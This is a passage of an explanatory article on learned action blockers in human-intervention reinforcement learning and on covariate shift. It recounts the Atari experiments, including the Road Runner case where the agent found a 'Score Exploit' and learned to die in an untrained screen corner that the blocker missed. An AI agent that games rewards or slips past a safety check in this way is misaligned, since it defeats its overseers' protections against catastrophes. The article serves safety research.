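# Covariate shift between a blocker's training states and the states of an improving policy

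## Learned action blockers and covariate shift

A learned action blocker is a safety device for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The blocker is a classifier that receives the current situation and the program's proposed action, then either allows the action or stops it. Its developers train it on the decisions of a human who watched the program's early attempts. After the human leaves, the program keeps improving, and the blocker has to classify situations that the early attempts seldom or never produced. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch covariate shift. It matters here because the blocker has to catch every one of a small number of disastrous actions, and a classifier can be very accurate on familiar inputs and still fail on a rare unfamiliar one.

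### Why trial and error needs an overseer

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it is in some state (in a video game, roughly what is on the screen), takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), and training moves the policy toward that goal.

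A model-free agent, one that doesn't build a predictive model of its environment, learns which actions earn which rewards by trying them. This is fine for most purposes, but not when some actions are catastrophic. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) defines catastrophic actions as those that the human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. For example, an overseer can tolerate a learner that drives too slowly but not one that hits a pedestrian. Yet without prior knowledge, the agent will not avoid hitting pedestrians until it has hit one, or done something similar, and received the bad reward.

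A larger penalty does not help, because it arrives after the event. What the agent learns may not last either. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders describes an agent that has learned to stop running people over. Its new experience contains no such accidents, so it gradually forgets that they are bad and has to cause a few more to relearn this. Practice in a simulator would avoid the harm, but for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately enough. Imitating a human driver gives a safer start, but any deviation from the human can be dangerous, and further reinforcement learning can cause catastrophes again.

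Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the difficulty to a toy problem, "Heaven or Hell", in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell from experience which is which before it chooses. Avoiding an untried action could mean missing the high reward, and trying it could mean permanently low reward, so someone who already knows the right action has to tell the agent.

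### The HIRL procedure

In Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), a scheme from Saunders and colleagues, a human overseer checks each of the agent's actions before it takes effect in the environment.

The human oversight phase begins with an untrained agent. At every step, the human sees the state s and the proposed action a. If the action is acceptable, it goes through and the agent receives the ordinary reward. If the action is catastrophic, the human sends a safe action a* to the environment in its place, and the agent receives a penalty r* instead of the reward that a* would have earned. Each pair (s, a) goes into a dataset, labeled as blocked or not blocked. In the experiments, which used Atari video games, this phase lasted 4.5 hours. Two of the paper's authors oversaw the agent, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up.

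Then the game pauses and the researchers train the blocker, a convolutional neural network. Its input is a colour picture of the screen, shrunk to 105 by 80 pixels, plus a code for the proposed action. Its output, p, estimates the probability that the human would have blocked that action. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for actions the human blocked and −log(1 − p) for actions the human allowed. Wrongly predicting a block therefore adds as much loss as wrongly predicting no block with the same confidence.

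A miss, where the blocker lets a catastrophic action through, is much worse than a false positive, where it stops a safe one. The scheme accounts for this through the threshold, the value of p above which the blocker stops an action. With a threshold of 0.5, an action with an estimated 30% chance of catastrophe would go through. With a threshold of 0.01, the blocker would stop it, along with many harmless actions. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the task. In a shorter conference version of *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) add that they chose the threshold by looking at the catastrophes already in the dataset, aiming for no misses.

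The blocker replaces the human once it performs well on labelled examples held out from its training. The game then returns to full speed, and the agent trains for another 12 to 24 hours while the blocker receives no further training. The blocker stays on permanently because the agent may still propose a catastrophic action at random or after forgetting the penalty.

The procedure was tested only on catastrophes that a correction at the last moment can avert, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. It can also let through an action that scores above the threshold. One of the two methods for replacing a blocked action makes the agent choose again, but always allows the action with the lowest score so that the agent has a move, even when every action scores above the threshold.

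The blocker takes over from the human because nobody can watch an agent through the many millions of frames that training takes. In the experiments, the blocker stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders but not in Road Runner. Roboticists still use learned predictors of human intervention. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes a manipulation system that predicts whether the operator will take over at the next step and penalises the robot's policy accordingly. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the agent requests a demonstration when a model predicts that a human would intervene, and it makes fewer requests as its behaviour comes closer to the human's.

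HIRL's blocker cannot ask a human for help after handover, which is a concern for theoretical reasons. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, an algorithm either queries its mentor constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. They also show that if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in a standard sense, the rate of queries can fall towards zero over time without making catastrophe nearly certain. HIRL stops all queries at a fixed time, so it relies on the blocker having learned the human's rule for all later states from 4.5 hours of decisions.

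### What covariate shift means here

Saunders and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, writing that the blocker's task is "not a standard classification task because the distribution on state-action pairs shifts" as the agent learns. One of them, Evans, had raised it earlier in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners* (2017), a poster that outlined the scheme and listed "robust generalization" among its problems.

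To state the shift exactly, let y be 1 if a state-action pair is catastrophic and 0 if it is safe. The visitation distribution P(s, a) is how often each pair occurs when a given policy runs in the environment. Write P₀ for the period in which the human was watching and P₁ for some later policy. Covariate shift, in the definition that Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, propose, is the case where

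P₀(s, a) ≠ P₁(s, a), while P₀(y | s, a) = P₁(y | s, a).

Under covariate shift, the inputs ("covariates") occur in different proportions, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. In the Pong experiment, for example, the researchers made a strip at the bottom of the screen off limits. Steering the paddle into it is equally catastrophic throughout training, but a skilled player faces that decision from different positions and at a different rate than a beginner does.

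Two other changes would also cause a blocker to make mistakes. If the overseer decided halfway through that a previously tolerated action was catastrophic, the labels would change, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift. If the game's rules changed so that the same action in the same state led to a different next state, the transition dynamics would shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of five sources of shift.

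Wibowo and colleagues reserve the term "distributional shift" for cases where a mechanism that generates the interaction has changed, so they would not apply it to a mismatch that comes from ordinary policy updates alone. That restriction is useful for someone building an agent. A blocker's situation is different because the agent's policy helps generate the blocker's inputs, so an ordinary policy update is enough to change them.

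The clean definition holds for the full state of the game, but the blocker in the Atari experiments received a single picture, which does not show how fast anything is moving. If the same picture can precede either a collision or a narrow escape, the share of collisions among such pictures may depend on how the agent plays, so P(y | picture, action) can also change slightly. The main effect is still covariate shift.

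### Miss rate, catastrophe rate and total error

Three different numbers can describe how well a blocker is doing.

- The miss rate is the share of attempted catastrophic actions that the blocker lets through.
- The catastrophe rate is the number of catastrophes that actually happen, per frame or per step.
- The total error is the share of all state-action pairs, safe and catastrophic, that the blocker misclassifies.

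The invented counts below follow one blocker, with a fixed threshold, as the agent changes. Each column covers 100,000 steps.

| | At handover | Later | Later still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted catastrophes | 1,000 | 100 | 400 |
| Misses | 10 | 5 | 200 |
| False positives | 1,990 | 495 | 300 |
| Miss rate | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| Catastrophes per 100,000 steps | 10 | 5 | 200 |
| Total error | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

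Between the first two columns, the miss rate rises fivefold, but the number of catastrophes halves because the agent attempts far fewer catastrophic actions. Someone who counted only catastrophes would wrongly conclude that the blocker had improved. Between the last two columns, catastrophes become forty times as frequent, but the total error stays the same.

Let q be the share of steps at which the agent attempts a catastrophe, m the blocker's miss rate, and f the share of safe actions that the blocker stops. The catastrophe rate per step is q × m, and the total error is q × m + (1 − q) × f. When q is small, the total error mostly measures f. In the middle column, a blocker that never stopped anything would have a miss rate of 100% but a total error of 0.1%, one fifth that of the blocker in the table.

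### What the held-out test measures

The decision to hand over rests on the blocker's score on held-out data. Let e(s, a) be 1 if the blocker misclassifies the pair (s, a) and 0 if it is right. The held-out test estimates the sum of P₀(s, a) × e(s, a) over all pairs, while the error under a later policy is the sum of P₁(s, a) × e(s, a). Because the blocker is the same in both sums, e is too. Only the weights differ, and the held-out test provides no information about P₁.

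Suppose the blocker is wrong throughout a region that accounts for one in 10,000 pairs while the human watches. That region adds 0.01 percentage points to the held-out error, too little to notice. If a later policy spends a fifth of its time there, the region adds 20 points to the blocker's error on that policy's pairs. The density ratio P₁/P₀, which is how many times more often the later policy produces a pair than the early agent does, is 2,000 in this region. If the early agent never went there, the ratio is infinite and the held-out error does not depend on the region.

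The held-out data come from the policy at handover and all the less skilled policies before it, because the dataset starts with the agent's first random moves. A random split makes the test even easier, because consecutive video game frames are nearly identical, so near-copies of the training frames end up in the test set.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, measured how badly such a test can mislead. They fitted straight lines to 150 noisy samples of a curve, with training inputs clustered around 1 and test inputs around 2. Choosing the one tuning parameter by ordinary cross-validation, a repeated form of the held-out test, gave an average error of 0.356 on the test inputs, compared with 0.069 for the best possible choice. Multiplying each held-out error by its density ratio gave 0.077, and they proved that this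 weighting makes the estimate almost unbiased. The proof requires the ratio to be finite and known. In practice one estimates it from a sample of the new inputs, but no such sample exists at handover because the later policy does not exist yet.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, study a related failure in robots that copy a human demonstrator. In ordinary supervised learning, low held-out error implies low test error. They attribute the breakdown of this rule to feedback, since each action helps determine the next input. In their main example, a self-driving car brakes by mistake, then brakes again because it has just braked. The car's own errors carry it away from its training data. A blocker's inputs shift mostly because the agent improves, so they would change even if the blocker had made no mistakes.

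Even for the early policies, the test gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate, because catastrophes are few. The Pong dataset contained 120. If the researchers had kept all of them for testing, a blocker with true miss rate m would have caught every one with probability (1 − m)¹²⁰, which stays above 5% for any m up to about 2.5%. The researchers also picked the threshold so that the blocker missed none of the catastrophes they had gathered, so a perfect record on those examples is partly a result of that choice.

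Saunders said in the 2020 interview that if the agent does not encounter some kinds of situations until late in training, either the human has to watch the whole time or something has to detect the new situations and bring the human back.

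## The Atari experiments: blockers that held and one that failed

Saunders and colleagues tested HIRL on three Atari games. Losing a video game does no real harm, so they chose one outcome in each game to treat as catastrophic.

| | Pong | Space Invaders | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | The paddle enters a strip at the bottom of the screen | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent loses a life on Level 1 |
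| Agent's learning algorithm | A3C | Double DQN | A3C |
| Blocker's convolutional layers | 2, with 4 filters each | 4, with 16 filters each | 4, with 16 filters each |
| Blocker's hidden layers | 2, with 10 units each | 2, with 20 units each | 2, with 20 units each |
| Replacement for a blocked action | Always "up" | The same move without firing | The agent chooses again |

A3C and Double DQN are common learning algorithms. A3C trains a network that gives each action a probability, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities. Double DQN trains a network that estimates how much reward will follow each action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The blockers were much smaller than the agents' networks. In Space Invaders, for example, the agent had a hidden layer of 512 units, while the blocker had two hidden layers of 20 units each.

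The researchers compared HIRL with two other arrangements. In one, nobody ever intervened. In the other, a human blocked catastrophes during the first phase, as in HIRL, but afterwards nothing blocked them and the agent only received a penalty for each one. In Pong and Road Runner, the researchers made the penalty larger than the total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so no reward gained by causing a catastrophe could outweigh it. They could not do this in Space Invaders, because their Double DQN setup clipped every reward to +1 or −1.

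### Pong and Space Invaders

With a blocker, the agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The penalty alone reduced the total, but the catastrophe rate did not appear to be approaching zero in any game.

The Pong blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on. The researchers attached it to A3C agents with different network designs and settings, to a Double DQN agent, and to an A3C agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden strip. The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all of these agents still mastered the game.

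Saunders and colleagues report in the conference version that the human labelled about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders, while the agent needed 5 million to reach its final level of play. The blocker therefore oversaw more than 99% of that training. To prepare it, the researchers started some episodes beneath barriers that the early agent would otherwise have avoided.

### Why the Pong agent keeps attempting catastrophes

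An agent that has mastered Pong still tries to enter the strip about once in every 100,000 frames, or once in 100 episodes. Saunders and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that A3C chooses actions at random, so it will occasionally pick a very unlikely one. The second is that continued training might make the network forget the penalty. To tell these apart, they switched off the randomness, the learning, or both, and counted attempted catastrophes per episode (standard errors in brackets).

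| | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of action | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

Switching off the learning cut the catastrophe rate to a quarter, while switching off only the randomness made it more than six times higher. The researchers concluded that forgetting was the main cause. The probability that the trained network gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

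The paper does not explain why removing the randomness made things worse. One possibility is that an agent that chooses at random samples the bad action while its probability is still fairly low, receives the penalty, and corrects itself. An agent that always takes the most probable action doesn't try the bad action, and so isn't penalized for it, until that action has become the most probable one.

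Other researchers have found the same kind of instability. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, report that even on toy problems, agents periodically forget catastrophic states and return to them. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that in algorithms like DQN, which estimate the value of each action, a handful of learning updates can change the preferred action in a large fraction of states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes a similar effect in networks that output the policy directly, as A3C's does. Each update can change the output for states outside the training batch.

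The blocker therefore has to stay in place for as long as the agent keeps learning. In Pong, one could perhaps remove it after stopping the learning and fixing the policy to its most probable actions, since the agent attempted no catastrophes in the test with this fixed policy. That would not be a safe rule for other games. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) reports 43 safety analyses for each of seven learning algorithms, and the trained agents satisfied the safety property in only 72 of the 301. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, but no algorithm passed half of its analyses.

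The rate of attempts also affects how much the perfect record in Pong proves. Evans's slides, *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, which reproduce pages from an early draft of the paper, give the length of the Pong test as ten million frames. At one attempt per 100,000 frames, the trained agent would have made about 100 attempts. A blocker that missed 3% of catastrophic actions would still have about a 5% chance of stopping 100 in a row. The draft gives a rate of one attempt per 10,000 frames, which would mean about 1,000 attempts and a much stricter test. The agent that favored the strip presumably made many more attempts, so its result is better evidence, although the paper doesn't count them.

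### Why a rule about one coordinate survives the shift

The distribution of states the Pong agent visited certainly changed as its play improved, but the blocker still worked because almost none of this change affected the correct label.

Whether an action is catastrophic depends only on the action a and the paddle's height h above the forbidden strip. If the blocker's output also depends only on h and a, its error under a later policy is the sum of P₁(h, a) × e(h, a), where P₁ is how often that policy produces each pair and e is the blocker's error rate on it. The ball, the opponent and the score don't appear in this sum. The density ratio for complete screen images may be infinite, because an expert produces images that a beginner never does, but the ratio for pairs of height and action is much smaller. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so within a few hours it has taken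 the paddle to most of the permitted heights and tried moving both ways from them.

The game's geometry also helps, because the paddle can only enter the strip by crossing its upper edge. As long as the blocker classifies actions correctly at that edge, even an agent whose policy favours moving lower will propose catastrophic actions only at heights that the human has already labelled.

The network might still respond to the rest of the screen. With only 120 catastrophes to learn from, it could have picked up some accidental feature of a beginner's game. The draft in the slides by Evans describes a more direct check. The researchers ran the blocker on all 1,000 frames of one game and plotted its output against the paddle's distance from the strip. The training data contained no frames at a distance of less than 20, because the human had always stepped in before the paddle got that close.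 The blocker still stopped every "down" action at these distances.

The blocker extrapolated correctly, but imperfectly. Its output for "down" fell as the paddle moved further into the unfamiliar region, even though "down" is most clearly wrong there. It also blocked most "up" actions in that region, which would have moved the paddle to safety. This did no harm in Pong, because every blocked action was replaced with "up". In a game with a different replacement rule, blocking the actions that lead to safety could be dangerous.

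Space Invaders has a similarly simple catastrophe. Whether a shot hits a barrier depends mainly on whether the agent is under one when it fires. In Road Runner, by contrast, the agent can meet its pursuer in many places on the screen.

### Road Runner and the Score Exploit

Road Runner is a side-scrolling game in which the player controls a bird chased by a coyote. The bird earns points by eating seed and knocking out the coyote, and it loses a life if the coyote touches it. On Level 1 the player can easily avoid this by running away.

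However, an agent can earn more if the bird dies at a precise moment. The agent then repeats part of Level 1, where it scores more than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues call this the "Score Exploit". It was a known problem, and Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, list Road Runner among eight Atari games where simple random exploration finds a score exploit. They define this as a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) notes that agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner through an exploit that looks very different from human play.

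The blocker was supposed to prevent every death on Level 1, which would have eliminated the exploit. Deaths were very rare early in training, but the death rate rose after 16 million frames and eventually came close to the rate for an agent with no oversight.

The researchers watched videos of the agent to find out why. The blocker was still preventing the usual version of the exploit, but the agent had found another. It moved the bird along the very top of the screen to the right corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The researchers suggest that the blocker failed because this position looks different from the others. In preliminary experiments, agents had found different weaknesses in an even earlier version of the blocker.

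The paper describes the agent as "adversarial", but it didn't need a model of the blocker to find the gap. The agent chose actions partly at random, and when the blocker missed a fatal action, the agent received the game's reward for dying instead of a penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning then made that action more frequent.

The death rate had also spiked a few times before the agent discovered the corner. The agent's reward fell during these spikes, so they were not versions of the exploit. They show that an ordinary change of policy could already expose weaknesses in the blocker. These deaths brought the agent no reward and the spikes passed, unlike the deaths in the corner, which brought high reward and continued.

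All of these figures are catastrophe rates. For Road Runner, the paper does not report how many fatal actions the agent attempted, so readers cannot calculate the blocker's miss rate. If the agent attempted more fatal actions and the blocker missed the same share as before, that could explain part of the rise in deaths, but probably not all of it, because the videos show the blocker stopping one way of dying and letting another through.

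### Twenty minutes of label corrections

After the failure, Saunders and colleagues went back to the 20,000 frames that they had used to train the blocker and looked for wrong labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and trained the blocker again. The results, in deaths per frame, were:

| | Deaths per frame | Equivalent to one death in |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| Failed blocker (average) | 0.002 | 500 frames |
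| Blocker trained on corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

Correcting the labels on old frames made deaths twenty times rarer, even though the researchers added no frames from the later policy. This result fits poorly with the explanation the paper emphasises, that the agent found ways of dying unlike anything in the training set. If the blocker had failed only because it had never seen the bird in the corner, the corrections should not have helped much.

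One of several possible explanations for the improvement is that the wrong labels had caused the failure. If the human reacted too late to some fatal actions, the dataset would have recorded them as allowed. The blocker would then have learned that some encounters with the coyote are acceptable, and an agent rewarded for dying would eventually have found such encounters. In that case, the blocker's errors in the corner resulted from labeling mistakes the human made elsewhere.

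Alternatively, the early data may have lacked states like the corner, and the corrections may have helped indirectly. Cleaner labels could have trained the network to recognize imminent collisions more consistently, even in an unfamiliar part of the screen. Distribution shift would then have caused the failure, and the experiment would show that better labels can make a blocker more robust to it.

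Luck may also have played a part. A network retrained from new random weights will make different mistakes, and a new agent may not encounter the ones that remain. The paper does not report how many runs each death rate is based on. Agents defeated earlier blockers in different ways, which suggests that the outcome varied a good deal between versions.

In Road Runner, the blocker always allowed the action with the lowest score. A bird trapped in a corner may have no safe action left, and the agent would then die even if the blocker rated every move as dangerous. The paper does not report the blocker's outputs in the corner, so it is unclear whether any deaths happened this way.

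Under all of these explanations, the rise in deaths after 16 million frames must have come from a change in what the agent did, because neither the blocker nor the rules of the game changed after the handover. In the notation used earlier, e(s, a) stayed fixed while P₁(s, a) moved towards pairs where e was 1. The experiment does not show whether e was 1 in the corner because the training data had no coverage there or because the labels were wrong.

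The paper doesn't report two simple tests that would have helped to separate these causes. The first is to run the corrected blocker on recordings of the corner deaths and see whether it now recognises them. The second is to train blockers on all four combinations of old or corrected labels, with or without frames from the corner, and repeat each several times.

The distinction matters because people can correct wrong labels before the handover if they know where to look, but more careful work on the old frames may not help with a situation those frames don't contain. Even wrong labels are hard to find with the usual held-out test, though. If the human makes the same kind of mistake throughout the dataset, the held-out part will contain it too, and the test will count a blocker that copies it as correct. The cleaning method for Space Invaders and Road Runner had a similar limitation. The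 researchers reviewed whole episodes and checked individual frames where the blocker disagreed with the label, but the second step cannot find errors that the blocker has already learned.

The corrected blocker still did not meet the paper's standard of zero catastrophes. At one death per 10,000 frames, an agent would die about 1,600 times over the 16 million frames that passed before the earlier blocker failed.

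### Limits and later tests

The Atari results come from only three games and small networks, and the test conditions favoured HIRL in some ways. All of the catastrophes could be avoided at the last moment, and all could happen at the start of a game, where an untrained agent would encounter them. The 2018 conference version covers only Pong and Space Invaders, so it omits the Road Runner failure.

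Two later papers build directly on HIRL, but neither repeats the Road Runner test. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, used two small grid worlds, in which an agent moves from square to square and has to avoid fire or water. They compared an ordinary learner with a hybrid, which first learned to predict its environment and planned its moves with those predictions. A human blocked unsafe actions for up to 1,000 steps before a trained blocker took over. The total numbers of catastrophes during training were:

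| | Fire world, no blocker | Fire world, blocker | Water world, no blocker | Water world, blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 162 | 54 | 188 | 157 |
| Hybrid | 49 | 7 | 100 | 22 |

In the water world, blockers trained on 1,000 steps caught 96% of dangerous actions in a held-out test when the data came from the ordinary learner, and 100% when they came from the hybrid. Given these scores, 157 and 22 catastrophes look surprisingly high. Repeated attempts may be part of the explanation. With a miss rate of 4%, an agent would cause 157 catastrophes in about 3,900 attempts, or roughly three in each of its 1,200 episodes. But repeated attempts can't cause catastrophes if the blocker never misses, so the perfect score on the hybrid's data must have overstated how reliable that blocker was in use. Without a count of attempts, it is impossible to say how much of this comes from a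 shift in the agent's states and how much from a test set too small to reveal rare errors. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that a blocker is especially hard to train for states the agent has never encountered.

More data also helped. With 2,000 labelled steps instead of 500, the blocker's overall accuracy rose from 57% to 86% on the ordinary learner's data, and from 78% to 100% on the hybrid's. The researchers think the hybrid produced better training data because it explored more randomly. But these were held-out tests, and the paper does not show whether the blockers trained on 2,000 steps held up better as the agent improved.

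*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of HIRL on five simulated control tasks, with five runs of each. The blocker combined four networks, each with four layers of 128 units, so it was considerably larger than the Atari blockers. The agent sometimes started close to an obstacle so that there would be enough examples of danger. HIRL prevented the catastrophes in one task and failed in the other four.

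In two of the tasks, a puck had to reach a target without touching a forbidden area. HIRL succeeded in the task where the puck could stop at once. In the other, the puck needed about 13 steps to stop from full speed, and the blocker often intervened too late. The obstacle was the same in both tasks, so the longer braking distance explains the failure better than unfamiliar states do. Xu and colleagues dealt with the braking distance by having the agent simulate its next few steps and intervening when the simulation ended in a catastrophe.

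One of their comparison agents shows how danger can appear late in training. In a task where a four-legged robot has to walk around an obstacle, an agent without a blocker caused few catastrophes at first because it could not walk far enough to reach the obstacle. The number of catastrophes then rose suddenly.

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) tested a blocker in grid worlds unseen in training, where it reduced catastrophes but seemed overcautious. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Road Runner experiment with more data, a larger network, or the label corrections tested separately. Some newer systems do not use a fixed blocker. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a robot-learning system, the component that decides when to intervene keeps learning alongside the policy, and a human can still take over.

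## What human-supervised early play leaves out of the training data

A blocker learns from a few hours of play by an agent that has barely begun to train. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) described a forerunner of HIRL in which a table can serve as the blocker if the world has a small number of states. A program stores every action that the human blocks and blocks it from then on. The human may therefore have to keep watching until the agent has attempted each catastrophic action once.

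A classifier needs less than this, because it can generalise from one catastrophic action to similar ones. But it still needs some examples of each kind, and the human can only supply them when the agent attempts that kind of catastrophe. Suppose the agent does so with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that n steps contain no example is (1 − p)ⁿ. The Pong training set had about 20,000 observations, so a kind of catastrophe attempted once every 20,000 steps on average would have a 37% chance of being absent from it. If the agent cannot yet reach a kind of catastrophe, p is zero and the training set will contain no examples of it.

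### Places and speeds beyond the early agent

The three Atari games avoided this problem because all of their catastrophes could happen near the start. Saunders and colleagues write that the labour would have grown by orders of magnitude if the human had needed to watch until the agent reached Level 2 of Road Runner.

Saunders and colleagues' main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a game they did not test, with walking off a ledge as the imagined catastrophe. Each level has 24 rooms. To leave the first one, the agent must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. Bellemare and colleagues found that after 50 million frames, an agent with a bonus for exploring had seen 15 rooms and one without it had seen two. Saunders and colleagues estimate that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that a human would need at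 least a year to watch them. Even at 0.1 seconds per frame, which they treat as the fastest a human can work, 100 million frames take about 2,800 hours, or 350 eight-hour days.

Agents have improved since then. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that learns skills lasting several steps, such as crossing a room. Its median score in Montezuma's Revenge is 5,108, above the human reference score of 4,753. But at a checkpoint 0.4% of the way through training, after 800,000 frames and 200,000 decisions (one every four frames), it had seen only the first room. At the Pong overseers' speed of 0.8 seconds per observation, a human would have spent 44 hours on those decisions without labelling anything outside that room.

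Saved games help less than one might expect, and a car on a real road cannot use them. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) tested two exploration methods that can return to any saved state. They reached all 24 rooms of the first level in about 60% of runs, after a median of 42 to 43 million frames. That is more than 10 million decisions, or about 97 days of nonstop watching.

A blocker will not necessarily make mistakes in a room missing from its training data. Lintunen and Machado tried skills from the early checkpoint in rooms that the agent had never entered, and two of these skills still used ropes and avoided deadly skulls. But the researchers selected these two as illustrations. Some later rooms are also dark unless the agent has found a torch, and a blocker probably learns little about dark rooms from pictures of the first room.

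The early agent is also limited in speed. Abel and colleagues point out that a blocker must intervene earlier for a fast car than for a slow one, just as it had to for the puck with the long braking distance. If the early agent never drives fast, the dataset will contain many cases where braking late was fine and none where it was too late. The blocker may then encounter speeds that are missing from its training data, even on streets that the data covers.

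### What follows a blocked action

Abel and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a grid that contains pits of lava. When the agent tries to step into one, the human keeps the agent on its current square and gives it a large penalty. The data therefore include the attempt, but no state in which the agent is in the lava.

HIRL has the same gap. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. While the human is watching, a safe action a* replaces a blocked action a, so the next state comes from T(s′ | s, a*). After handover, if the blocker fails to block a, the game executes it and the next state comes from T(s′ | s, a). The dataset contains that state only if the agent can also reach it through permitted actions, or if the human failed to block an unsafe action. A more vigilant human therefore leaves fewer examples in the blocker's training data of what happens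 after a mistake.

This gap in the data does no harm when the catastrophe ends the episode, since the blocker has no further actions to judge. In Pong, play continues after a catastrophe, so the blocker has to classify moves at paddle heights that are absent from its training data. The next section explains how one miss can lead to others.

Blocking can also keep the agent from discovering that dying leads to reward. In Road Runner, the Score Exploit yields reward only after the bird has died. If the human prevents every death, the agent never collects that reward and has no reason to look for ways of dying. The human then sees the agent about to die by accident, but doesn't see the deliberate attempts it would make if it had learned to gain reward by dying.

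### The agent's reaction to being blocked

The penalty for a blocked action is meant to change the agent's behaviour, but in Space Invaders the change left gaps in the blocker's training data. The agent begins each episode on the left of the screen. When the human stopped it from shooting the left barrier, it learned to stay to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalty. For many episodes it never went under the middle or right barrier, so the human had no chance to block a shot there. Saunders and colleagues estimated that covering the other two barriers by waiting for the agent to reach them would take 70 hours of labelling.

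During human oversight, the researchers alternated the agent's starting position between the left, the centre and the right. After the human had finished, every episode began on the left again. This kept the oversight phase to 4.5 hours. It worked because the researchers could see which barriers were missing from the data and could place the agent beneath them. They didn't start Road Runner episodes in the top right corner because they didn't yet know that the corner mattered.

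*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) found similar behaviour in a simulated moon lander. A program acting as the overseer stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A method that learned only to avoid these interventions kept the lander away from the ground altogether. A second method, which also kept the new policy close to an earlier one, learned to land.

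Their mathematics shows why very different policies can be equally good at avoiding interventions. Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the overseer intervenes on a state-action pair. The intervention rate under a policy with visitation distribution P is the sum of P(s, a) × φ(s, a) over all pairs, which is linear in P. The visitation distributions that policies can produce form a polytope (a many-sided solid), so those with the lowest intervention rate make up one of its faces. When the overseer rules out only a few actions, this face is large. It includes the distributions of a lander that touches down gently and of one that hovers forever.

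An agent that hides beside the left barrier and an expert that fires between the barriers can both avoid every intervention, although they visit very different states. HIRL's agent also receives the game's ordinary reward, so it has a reason to leave its hiding place eventually. If it leaves after handover, the blocker has to judge shots under barriers that the agent never approached in the blocker's training data.

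Roboticists now choose starting positions more systematically. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that learn from an operator's corrections. One policy succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from 25% of the starting states. With evenly spread starts, it therefore failed about 53% of the time in the difficult quarter and less than 1% elsewhere, so an operator using such starts would mostly watch the robot succeed. The paper's method returns to starts where the robot has just failed and spends the remaining episodes on the starts furthest from any tried so far. Combined with a learned model for choosing among the robot's possible actions, it raised final success on three real tasks by 10 to 34 percentage points over a standard way of learning from corrections.

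However, the method finds difficult starts by running the robot without help in each round and recording where it fails, which an overseer cannot do when the failures are catastrophes. Only the second half of the method, which spreads starts over untried states, could be used unchanged.

### The cost of waiting for catastrophes

Even in places that the agent keeps visiting, catastrophes become rare as it learns to avoid them. Saunders and colleagues give a formula for what this costs. Let t_human be the average time the human needs per observation, and N_all the number of observations in the training set. The total time C is

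C = t_human × N_all.

The blocker needs a certain number of catastrophes, N_cat. Let ρ (rho) be the number of observations per catastrophe, averaged over the whole period. Then N_all = ρ × N_cat, and

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat.

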